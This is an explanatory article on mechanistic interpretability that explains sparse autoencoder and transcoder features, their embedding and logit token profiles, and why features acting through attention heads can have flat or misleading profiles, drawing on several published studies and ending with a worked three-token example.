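# Sparse features that act through attention, and why token profiles miss them

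## Features, token profiles and attention heads

A large language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Within these layers, attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, small networks with a nonlinearity) process each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's outputs through the calculations inside it. Many of them break the model's internal activity into sparse features, units that are inactive on most text and ideally each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or Polish surnames.

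A common shortcut for interpreting a feature is to multiply its weights by the matrices that connect the model to its vocabulary. This gives a ranked list of tokens and requires no example text. But some features act through attention. They change which earlier positions the model draws on, or an attention head carries their content to a later position and transforms it on the way. For these features, the token list can be flat, incomplete or misleading.

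### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector per token position. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, which is the row for that token in the embedding matrix $W_E$. Each attention layer and each MLP then computes an output from the current vectors and adds it on. At layer $l$ and position $t$:

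$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads of the layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an analyst can take it apart again: the vector that reaches layer 10 equals the embedding plus the output of every earlier attention head and MLP, and its dot product with any direction splits into one term for each of them. The split is exact, but the terms are not independent of one another. A change to the output of layer 3 also changes what layers 4 and up compute.

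After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which, like $W_E$, is written here with one row per token. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 2, have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding ($W_U = W_E$). The direction that represents "freezer" in the input then also promotes "freezer" in the output. In models with untied embeddings, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, these two directions can be quite different.

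### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are poor units for analysing a model because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions and so has to give them overlapping directions.

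A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, turns it into a much longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and reconstructs $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, which penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activation, with the researcher setting the weight $\lambda$ of the activation penalty. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE might express the activation for the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" as a weighted sum of a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object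 feature and a playing-sports feature. The SAE learns such features in training without anyone specifying the categories, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce the MLP's output, again through a long, sparse $z$. It imitates a step of computation rather than describing an activation, so an analyst can substitute it for the MLP and trace features through it. Both methods are approximate, since an SAE leaves some reconstruction error and a transcoder's output differs somewhat from that of the real MLP.

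In either device, a feature is one entry of $z$ together with an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector $e_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. Its dot product with the activation, together with the bias, determines whether the feature is active and how strongly. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the feature adds this direction to the reconstruction or output in proportion to the feature's activation. Researchers describe the feature as reading with $e_i$ and writing with $d_i$.

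A feature's encoder vector detects the feature, and its decoder vector helps reconstruct the activation, so the two need not be the same. In a transcoder, the encoder vector reads the MLP's input and the decoder vector writes to its output. In an SAE, both vectors apply to the same activations, but they still differ because thousands of features overlap. Suppose two features have decoder vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5. If the first feature's encoder vector were a copy of its decoder vector, an activation containing only the second feature, at strength 1, would give the first a reading of 0.5. Making the encoder vector perpendicular to the second feature's decoder vector removes this false reading, and with suitable scaling the first feature's own direction still reads 1. The cosine between the first feature's encoder and decoder vectors is then about 0.87.

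Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the gap on published SAEs. In Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine between a feature's two vectors is about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values at every depth.

### The two token profiles

Each of a feature's vectors has a natural partner among the vocabulary matrices, which gives two profiles:

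$$\text{embedding profile} = W_E\, e_i, \qquad \text{logit profile} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(d_i)$$

The embedding profile lists how much each input token's embedding alone would push the feature towards being active. Dunefsky and colleagues call it a de-embedding. The logit profile lists how much the feature's decoder vector would raise or lower each output token's logit if it went straight to the end of the model. Norm is the model's final normalisation, which Liu and Deng apply to the decoder vector alone. Only differences within a logit profile matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift each profile so that its median is zero.

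Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the transcoder for GPT-2 small's first MLP whose embedding profile is easy to read. Its highest-scoring tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. So the feature probably fires on such surnames. That guess is fairly safe in the first layer, because only one attention layer stands between the embedding and the feature.

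Bricken and colleagues found a feature that activates on Arabic script and makes Arabic tokens more likely. Their evidence for what activates it comes from text rather than an embedding profile, because their SAE decomposes the neurons inside an MLP and its encoder vectors don't line up with token embeddings. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. To compute the feature's logit profile, its decoder vector must pass through the MLP's output weights before it reaches the unembedding. Nearly all tokens in this profile sit in one large lump around zero, while a much smaller lump far to the right consists of Arabic characters and the byte tokens from which the model assembles them. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the model's activations, the model's predictions of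 Arabic tokens in the sample texts got worse.

Liu and Deng show a feature from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B whose logit profile has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and other words related to cold at the top. They print only this output profile, but the input profile is likely to be about cold things too. Gemma is a tied model, which means it uses the same matrix for both profiles. The two can therefore differ only as far as the encoder vector differs from the normalised decoder vector, and the average cosine between those vectors is 0.8. How many features have profiles this clear depends a good deal on the model and the layer.

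### Attention heads

Many features respond to a token because of what came before it. Dunefsky and colleagues traced a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small that fires on semicolons inside citations, such as the one in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Part of its input came from features at the semicolon itself, and the rest came from features at earlier positions for an opening bracket, a surname and a year. Information from those earlier positions can only have reached the semicolon through attention heads.

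A head works as follows. For every position it multiplies the residual stream by three matrices, which yields a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. These are short vectors, of 64 entries in GPT-2 small. To update position $t$, the head compares its query with the key of each position $s$ up to and including $t$:

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(\text{score}_{t,s})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(\text{score}_{t,u})}$$

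Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the short vectors. The second formula is softmax again, but over positions instead of vocabulary entries. The resulting weights $a_{t,s}$ are the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $t$.

Softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to 100%. Three positions with scores of 2, 0 and 0 receive about 79%, 11% and 11% of the attention, and adding 5 to all three scores leaves these weights unchanged. A feature therefore changes the attention pattern only if it raises some scores more than others. Liu and Deng point out that the total attention a key receives is not fixed in this way, because softmax is applied separately for each later query, and one position can receive most of the attention from any number of them.

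The four matrices of a head only ever act in pairs, so researchers usually group them:

$$\text{score}_{t,s} = \frac{x_t^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_s$$

The first pair is the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. The second is the OV circuit, with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what information the head moves from those positions. $W_{OV}$ generally transforms this information, and it also discards part of it because the information has to pass through the low-dimensional value vector.

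The OV circuit is much easier to analyse than the QK circuit. For a fixed attention pattern, the head's output is linear in its input, so a feature with activation $z_i$ at position $s$ contributes $a_{t,s}\, z_i\, W_{OV}\, d_i$ at position $t$, whatever else is in the stream, and the contributions of several features add up. In the QK circuit, a score is a product of two streams, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features rather than single features. The softmax then makes every position's weight depend on every other position's score.

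Dunefsky and colleagues run the model on a prompt, record the attention pattern, and treat it as given, a practice they trace to Elhage and colleagues. This let them attribute the semicolon feature to surnames and years, and they argue, reasonably, that knowing what a head takes from each position is very useful by itself. But the method misses any feature that acts only by changing the attention pattern, and they list this as a limitation.

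A head applies its matrices to a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. The rescaling factor depends on everything in the stream at that position, so no feature's contribution is strictly independent of the others. Dunefsky and colleagues replace the factor with a constant estimated from the model's activations, while Liu and Deng normalise each decoder vector separately.

The attention score also depends on the distance between the two tokens, not just their content. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position in the text. These rotations affect the dot product only through the difference between them, which depends on the distance. Liu and Deng's formula for the score between two features has no term for distance, so it in effect evaluates every pair at distance zero.

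### Three roles in a head

An active feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream at its own position. A head in a later layer multiplies that vector, along with everything else at that position, by its query, key and value matrices, so the feature can affect the head through any of the three.

A query-side feature changes the query at its own position through $W_Q d_i$, and therefore which earlier positions score highly. A key-side feature changes the key at its position through $W_K d_i$, and therefore how much attention that position receives from later positions. A moved feature has its content carried through $W_{OV} d_i$, usually in changed form, to the positions that attend to it. A feature can have more than one of these roles. In the citation example, the surname feature is a moved feature. It may also be a key-side feature, if it helps cause heads to attend to its position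 from the semicolon, and some feature at the semicolon may be steering the query towards names. The analysis of that circuit could not settle either point because it held the attention pattern fixed.

None of the three products contains $W_E$ or $W_U$. Liu and Deng conclude that, on the query and key sides, a feature can play a precise role in routing attention without aligning with a recognisable token at the model's input or output.

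## What a token profile measures and how many features it describes

A token profile follows a single short route through the model. If a feature is active with strength $z_i$ at position $t$, the vector $z_i d_i$ that it adds to the residual stream there is still part of the sum after the last layer. Let $\sigma_t$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, and let $W_U$ absorb the normalisation's learned weights. The feature's direct effect on the logits at that position is then

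$$\frac{z_i}{\sigma_t}\, W_U\, d_i .$$

Up to scale, this is the logit profile. It leaves out every later head and MLP that responds to $d_i$, and every other position in the text.

The embedding profile is the same kind of object at the other end. Leaving aside normalisation and the bias, the reading of a feature at position $t$ splits into

$$e_i \cdot x_t = e_i \cdot W_E[\text{token}_t] + \sum_{\text{earlier heads}} e_i \cdot \text{attn}_t + \sum_{\text{earlier MLPs}} e_i \cdot \text{MLP}_t ,$$

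with a further term in GPT-2 for the position embedding. The embedding profile lists the first term for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier tokens can affect the feature only through attention heads, either directly or by changing what the MLPs receive, and the profile includes neither effect.

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) describes a feature in GPT-2 small that fires on women's first names. GPT-2 splits "Carole" into " Car" and "ole", and the feature fires on that "ole" but not on "ole" alone. The token embedding is the same in both cases, so the feature's embedding profile has only one score for "ole" and leaves out the effect of the preceding " Car".

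### The shapes of logit profiles

Bloom and Lin's post, from March 2024, was an early attempt to sort features by their logit profiles alone. They took an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and treated each feature's scores, one for each of about 50,000 tokens, as a statistical distribution. They computed its standard deviation (how widely the scores spread), its skewness (whether one side stretches further than the other) and its kurtosis (how heavy the tails are, with 3 as the value for a normal distribution). Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used the same statistics on GPT-2's neurons. Four classes of feature stood out:

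- Local context features have high kurtosis and a low standard deviation. They promote one token or a handful, such as closing brackets or closing quotation marks.
- Partition features have a high standard deviation, right skew and low kurtosis. The clearest ones have two humps, which separate tokens by whether they start with a space or a capital letter.
- Prediction features have high skewness and a standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07. They promote larger sets, such as digits, tokens in capitals or verbs of one form.
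- Suppression features have negative skew and low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin were unsure whether any clear boundary separates these from partition features.

Most profiles look less distinctive than this. They are roughly normal with some outliers, but the outliers often form a recognisable group. Bloom and Lin's example has words related to statistics at the top and nothing interpretable at the bottom. A feature with a bell-shaped profile can therefore still have a function, since a few dozen tokens in the tail barely change the shape of a distribution over 50,000.

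The top of the list can be misleading too. One feature's ten highest tokens showed no clear pattern, but when Bloom and Lin coloured the whole histogram by whether each token starts with a space, they found that the feature promotes tokens without one. Another feature scored highly in a statistical test for boys' names, but it also promoted "Mr", its lowest-scoring tokens mostly related to women, and it seemed to fire on punctuation after "he" or "his".

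Bloom and Lin did not count how many features fall into each class, and they warned that a feature's direct contribution to the logits is only part of its effect. They left open the role of features that compose weakly with the unembedding, meaning that $W_U d_i$ is small for every token. They suggested that such features might help predict tokens further ahead or affect the next token indirectly.

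### Profiles and behaviour

One can test whether a logit profile shows what a feature does to a model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares three ways of getting a language model to describe a feature. The usual method, MaxAct, gives the describing model the texts on which the feature is most active. VocabProj gives it the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens of the logit profile. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and gives the describing model the tokens whose logits change most. Because TokenChange runs the model being studied, it includes effects that pass through later heads and MLPs.

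To test how well a description captured a feature's effect on outputs, the researchers generated text while amplifying that feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A judge model then used the description to pick which of the three sets of texts came from the described feature, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded with 56.5% of the VocabProj descriptions, 54.9% of the TokenChange ones and 49.2% of the MaxAct ones.

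MaxAct did better than VocabProj at describing inputs, the reverse of the result for outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, and a description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, MaxAct passed 85.6% of the time and VocabProj 71.2%. Combining the methods generally did best on both the input and output tests.

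So the logit profile does contain information about outputs, though the judge still failed on more than 40% of VocabProj descriptions. A failure could come from a poor summary, a poor judge or a feature that acts indirectly, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a feature that you would misunderstand if you looked only at its inputs or only at its outputs. It activates on text about competition in business and promotes words about war, a connection that makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

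A feature may not promote the tokens in its logit profile, even if the profile is readable. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and took the top 20 tokens of each logit profile. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. They computed the output score by amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much more probable the list's best-ranked token became, with a weighting for rank.

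One feature in layer 8 has a logit profile that lists variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers had evidently treated the feature as information about the current word and predicted the word that usually follows. The profile is misleading because Gemma's embeddings are tied, meaning the model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. A feature in layer 22 whose profile lists forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produces sentences about hair.

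The same change appears across the whole sample. Features in the first half of each model tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third tend to have the reverse. In between, both scores are low. Arad and colleagues suggest that middle-layer features play intermediate roles. This is plausible, but the scores can't show what those roles are.

### WeightLens

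Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, built an automatic procedure on the two profiles and added a check against the model. The procedure, WeightLens, applies to transcoders. They ran it on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, working from the earliest layer upwards:

1. Compute both profiles and keep the outliers. A token counts as an outlier if its score lies at least 4 standard deviations from the profile's mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in the other two models. Outliers in the embedding profile are candidates for what activates the feature, and outliers in the logit profile are candidates for what it promotes.
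2. For every feature $j$ in an earlier layer, compute $d_j \cdot e_i$, which measures how strongly that feature's output drives the feature under study. Where this is an outlier too (3 standard deviations), add the earlier feature's own tokens to the list of candidate inputs.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The output tokens cannot go through this last check, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat them as an optional extra.

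The inherited tokens in step 2 matter because a feature's own embedding profile can be useless. For example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B fires on forms of the word "all", but the top tokens of its embedding profile are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its encoder vector lines up closely with the decoder vector of a layer 18 feature whose top embedding profile tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens can therefore find the right word by using the earlier feature's profile. But the product $d_j \cdot e_i$ compares two features at the same position, so this calculation doesn't involve any attention heads either.

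This procedure found at least one validated input token for 58.8% of GPT-2's transcoder features, 32.7% of Gemma's and 25.4% of Llama's. The share drops in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in those of GPT-2. Layer 12 of Gemma has few validated features, and most of its other features respond only to very specific contexts. The researchers suggest that the rotary position embeddings in Gemma and Llama may cause the drop, but they did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

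When WeightLens does produce a description, it compares well with descriptions based on activating text. The researchers scored both kinds on about 250 features per layer of Gemma. Clarity is high when texts written to fit the description activate the feature strongly. In layer 18, WeightLens scored 0.80 on clarity, and the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, scored 0.58. Neuronpedia did better on purity, which falls when a feature also fires on text outside its description. The gap was widest in layer 10, where WeightLens scored 0.29 and Neuronpedia scored 0.54. So the token lists tend to be accurate but incomplete. Neither kind of description was much help in predicting how changing a feature would affect the model's output.

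Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that their method captures context-dependent features poorly, and they give an example in their appendix. A feature in layer 3 fires on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. One of its strong connections comes from a layer 2 feature that fires on "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense. But "plots" on its own doesn't activate the layer 3 feature, so validation rejects the word. The only description left is "receptor", which does activate the feature but doesn't indicate any link to matplotlib.

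Some strong connections, however, are irrelevant. A feature in layer 21 fires mainly on insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but its strongest connections include a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Validation rightly removes the unrelated tokens in this case. But a connection that matters only in context can fail validation in the same way as one that never matters, because in both cases the token alone leaves the feature inactive. The researchers conclude that telling the two apart requires running the model on real text. They also report that unvalidated connections are especially noisy in the middle layers.

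### Counting readable profiles

Liu and Deng tried to count the features that a token profile describes using only weights. After comparing 23 candidate statistics, they chose three that correlate only moderately with one another:

- Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the top ten tokens are as strings. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one token into another, adjusts for length and averages over all pairs. "http" and "https" score highly.
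- Cosine similarity measures how close the embeddings of the top ten tokens are.
- Top-100 entropy applies a softmax to the hundred highest scores. It is low when one or a few tokens dominate, and reaches its maximum of $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ when all hundred scores are equal.

A feature counts as semantic if it passes a threshold on all three measures. For the logit profile, an average of 24.0% of features per layer pass in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The pass rate is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. The embedding profile gives a similar pattern, which is expected because the models use tied embeddings.

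In Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings, the two arms of the U appear in separate profiles. The logit profile's pass rate starts near zero and climbs to more than 50% in the final layer, while the embedding profile's pass rate starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model. Together with the "primary" feature, this suggests that the left arm of Gemma's U consists largely of features that recognise input tokens and have readable-looking logit profiles only because the embeddings are tied.

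The overall share of about a quarter is harder to interpret because it depends on how the thresholds were set. For the logit profile, Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, and applied the same values to every other layer. Half the features in the chosen layer therefore pass each criterion, whatever those features are like. An eighth would pass all three if the criteria were independent, and half would if the criteria ranked the features identically. A share of about a quarter is therefore unsurprising for criteria that partly agree.

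To see how much the choice of thresholds matters, Liu and Deng moved all three together from the 25th percentile to the 75th. The table shows the average percentage of features that pass.

| Percentile | Gemma-2-2B, logit profile | Gemma-2-9B, logit profile | Llama-3.1-8B, logit profile | Gemma-2-2B, embedding profile | Gemma-2-9B, embedding profile | Llama-3.1-8B, embedding profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
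| 25 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 33.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 17.3 | 7.2 |
| 75 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The share for Gemma's logit profiles can therefore be anywhere from about 10% to about 50%. The three statistics vary continuously, with no natural gap at which to put a cutoff. The pattern over depth is more stable. Across the whole sweep, the ranking of layers by logit-profile pass rate correlates at 0.95 or more with the ranking at the median, but for the embedding profile the correlation falls as low as 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B.

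The thresholds also differ a lot between models. To pass on the logit profile, a Gemma-2-9B feature needs an average cosine of 0.33 among its top tokens, while a Llama feature needs only 0.09, so the percentages can't show that one model has more readable features than another. For the embedding profile, the entropy thresholds in all three models are within 0.01 of the maximum, so a feature can pass even if its top hundred scores are almost equal. Liu and Deng don't normalise the encoder vector, and a softmax over small scores is nearly flat whatever their pattern, so this criterion probably reflects the size of the scores more than their pattern.

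The criteria also favour a particular kind of list. Names of colours share few letters, so they lower a feature's score on Levenshtein similarity. Yet when Liu and Deng asked a language model to judge token lists, their instructions gave a list of colours as an example of a coherent one. A partition feature that promotes every token without an initial space would probably fail as well, although its full profile is very clear.

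### Two checks on the count

The language model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For eight layers of each combination of model and profile, it received the top five tokens of 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three, unlabeled, and judged whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the classification at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good result, but the comparison leaves out every feature that passed one or two criteria, which are the hard cases. The model also received only token lists, so its answers are evidence about whether a list is coherent, not about what the feature does.

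Liu and Deng ran a causal check on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took semantic features with readable logit profiles, set each one's activation to zero on the prompt that activates it most, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. They paired each semantic feature with a comparison feature that had failed all three criteria, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length and was active at the same position, and did the same to it. Across 16 layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

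This is decent evidence that semantic features affect the tokens in their profiles, but it doesn't show that they promote those tokens in any practical sense, especially in early layers. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change is 1.36, which multiplies or divides a token's odds by about four. Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero at that depth of the same model. The two results are consistent if most of the affected tokens are so improbable that a fourfold change in their odds makes no practical difference.

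The test is weak evidence about the partners, because Liu and Deng measured the logit of a token from the semantic feature's profile, and there was no reason to expect another feature to affect that logit. In the same experiment, removing a semantic feature also changed the full distribution over next tokens much more than removing its partner did, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.016 to 0.38 against 0.0001 to 0.005. A reader could take this broader measure as stronger evidence that features with unreadable profiles do very little.

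That reading has two problems. First, zeroing a feature removes $z_i d_i$, but the researchers matched the pairs on the length of $d_i$ and not on the activation $z_i$. The semantic feature was at its peak on a prompt chosen for it, while its partner just happened to be active there, perhaps weakly. Second, the prompt ended at the token where the feature fired, so there were no later positions that could attend to that token because of the feature or receive the feature's content through a head.

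### What an unreadable profile leaves open

The lack of a readable profile does not show that a feature has no clear function. If it did, about three quarters of Gemma's features would have no clear function by Liu and Deng's thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rates for the two profiles cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%, so the same would be true of more than 98% of that layer's features. That is hard to believe, because the layer's output feeds twenty more layers.

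There is also a direct counterexample that doesn't involve attention. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's unembedding matrix has an effective null space, roughly a dozen of the 768 dimensions, which it maps to almost nothing. Certain neurons write almost entirely into this space, so their direct effect on every logit is close to zero. But they lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides the whole stream by a larger number. This shrinks the logits towards one another and makes the model less confident. The logit profile misses this effect because it normalises each decoder vector by itself, which leaves out how that vector changes the normalisation of the rest of the stream.

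SAE features can do the same. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features aligned with this null space and found them hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on. Some still changed the entropy of the model's output (how spread out its predictions are) far more than a random baseline did. Others in the same subspace did not, so an empty profile doesn't show whether a feature has this function.

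The best support for the inference comes from *Circuit Insights*, where features without a validated WeightLens description also got poor descriptions from activating text. Perhaps a feature has nothing simple to describe if two quite different methods both fail on it. But both methods mainly summarise the inputs that activate a feature, so both have difficulty with a feature that responds to a specific combination of earlier words, or one that matters because of what a later layer does with it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues recovered patterns for some context-dependent features with another method, CircuitLens, which traces activations back through attention heads. In most layers of Gemma, the features that fail Liu and Deng's semantic test also tend to have larger attention scores than the ones that pass.

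Some features with unreadable profiles may still be artefacts of training the SAE, or may have no function that anyone could state briefly. Others narrowly missed a threshold, or promote a set of tokens that the criteria don't cover. None of these studies reports what proportion of features falls into each group.

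## Features that decide where a head attends

Some of the features with unreadable profiles should be steering attention. The argument for this comes mostly from how a head is built, and it has four steps:

1. A feature can change a head's attention scores only through the head's query and key weights, which read a small part of the residual stream.
2. Nothing forces that part to line up with the directions that the unembedding turns into recognisable groups of tokens.
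3. When attention moves from one position to another, the head copies different content.
4. A feature can therefore change the model's output a great deal while its own logit profile gives no sign of it.

The conclusion is only that such features are possible. Measurement is needed to find out how many there are, and the steps of the argument hold better in some parts of a model than in others.

### What a head's scores depend on

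A head in GPT-2 small computes its queries and keys by multiplying the 768 entries of the normalised stream by matrices that return 64 numbers each. Each matrix therefore maps at least 704 dimensions to zero, and a feature whose decoder vector lies within those dimensions does not directly change the query or key. It can still affect the scores indirectly. If the feature lengthens the stream vector, normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream, which can change the scores even if $W_K d_i$ is zero. A feature several layers below the head can also affect it by changing what the layers in between write.

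A head's keys depend on only 64 dimensions, but a layer's twelve heads can together cover all 768. A random direction has, on average, a twelfth of its squared length inside any given head's 64 dimensions, so almost every feature changes almost every head's scores a little. A feature counts as having an attention role only if it changes a head's scores much more than a random direction would, and by enough to matter next to everything else in the score.

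### Directions for attention and directions for tokens

Training adjusts the query and key weights to improve predictions, and nothing requires them to share directions with $W_U$. But GPT-2's unembedding discards only about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, so most directions that a head reads also have some effect on the logits. A feature that only steers attention will therefore rarely have a profile of exact zeros. Its scores are more likely to be spread over unrelated tokens, because a direction can work well as a key without matching any particular group of tokens. Both kinds of profile count as flat here.

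Near-zero profiles do occur, and the clearest case is on the key side. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, ordered the directions of the residual stream in Meta's LLaMa2 models by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, and studied the weakest 5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first token of every text, almost entirely within that 5%. Later heads use the first token as an attention sink. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so when a head has nothing useful to retrieve, it puts its attention on that token.

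To test this, Cancedda removed bands of directions from the stream and measured the model's average loss on 405 short texts. Removing directions from only the first token kept the loss high until the weakest 5% was put back. When directions were instead swapped between texts, which changes every token except the first, restoring the weakest 5% made no such difference. The model could also do without many of the stronger directions. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, but keeping the weakest 5%, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

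This is good evidence that a signal with almost no effect through the unembedding can control attention across a whole model. It is also an extreme case, since the first token's vector is the same for every text and serves one crude function. From about layer 13 on, other tokens that attract attention from many later positions also have an unusually large share of their residual stream in the weak directions. But their vectors point in a different direction from the first token's, and Cancedda leaves open whether these tokens are sinks too.

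Attention and tokens are least separate where a head compares token identities. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes heads in GPT-2 small that attend from a word to its earlier occurrence, even in random sequences of tokens. The queries and keys of such a head must encode the token's identity, and in early layers the obvious source is the token's embedding. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so the same direction also promotes that token in the output. A feature that steers one of these heads could therefore have a readable logit profile, but the profile would show the token the head is matching, which the feature may not make more likely. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the heads' weights compare embeddings directly.

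Early layers are a problem for the argument even in models without tied embeddings. In the first third of Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that features with readable embedding profiles can have higher attention scores than the rest, the reverse of what they found in most of Gemma 2. They suggest that attention is also used to pass on newly read tokens. These features have unreadable logit profiles, as the argument predicts, but an analyst could learn from their embedding profiles what activates them, though not that they also attract or direct attention.

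### A three-token example

The third step works because a head's output is a weighted average of what the head takes from each position. Shifting attention weight between positions changes that average whenever the positions hold different content. A model with a three-dimensional residual stream and three tokens is enough to show how large the effect can be.

Tokens A, B and C have unembedding vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$, so the third axis has no effect on any logit. A head at the last position attends to two earlier positions. It would output $(2,0,0)$, which favours A, if it attended only to the first, and $(0,2,0)$, which favours B, if it attended only to the second. For simplicity, the residual stream at the last position contains only the head's output, and there is no normalisation. The two attention scores are equal, so each position gets half the attention, the head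 outputs $(1,1,0)$, and A and B have the same logit.

Now a feature becomes active at the first position. Its decoder vector is $(0,0,1)$ and its activation is 3. The head's keys read the third axis in such a way that each unit adds 1 to the score, so the first position's score rises by 3. Its share of the attention becomes

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+1} \approx 0.953 ,$$

and the head's output becomes about $(1.905,\,0.095,\,0)$. The logit of A is now 1.81 higher than that of B, and A's probability has gone from 49% to 84%. The feature's logit profile is zero for all three tokens.

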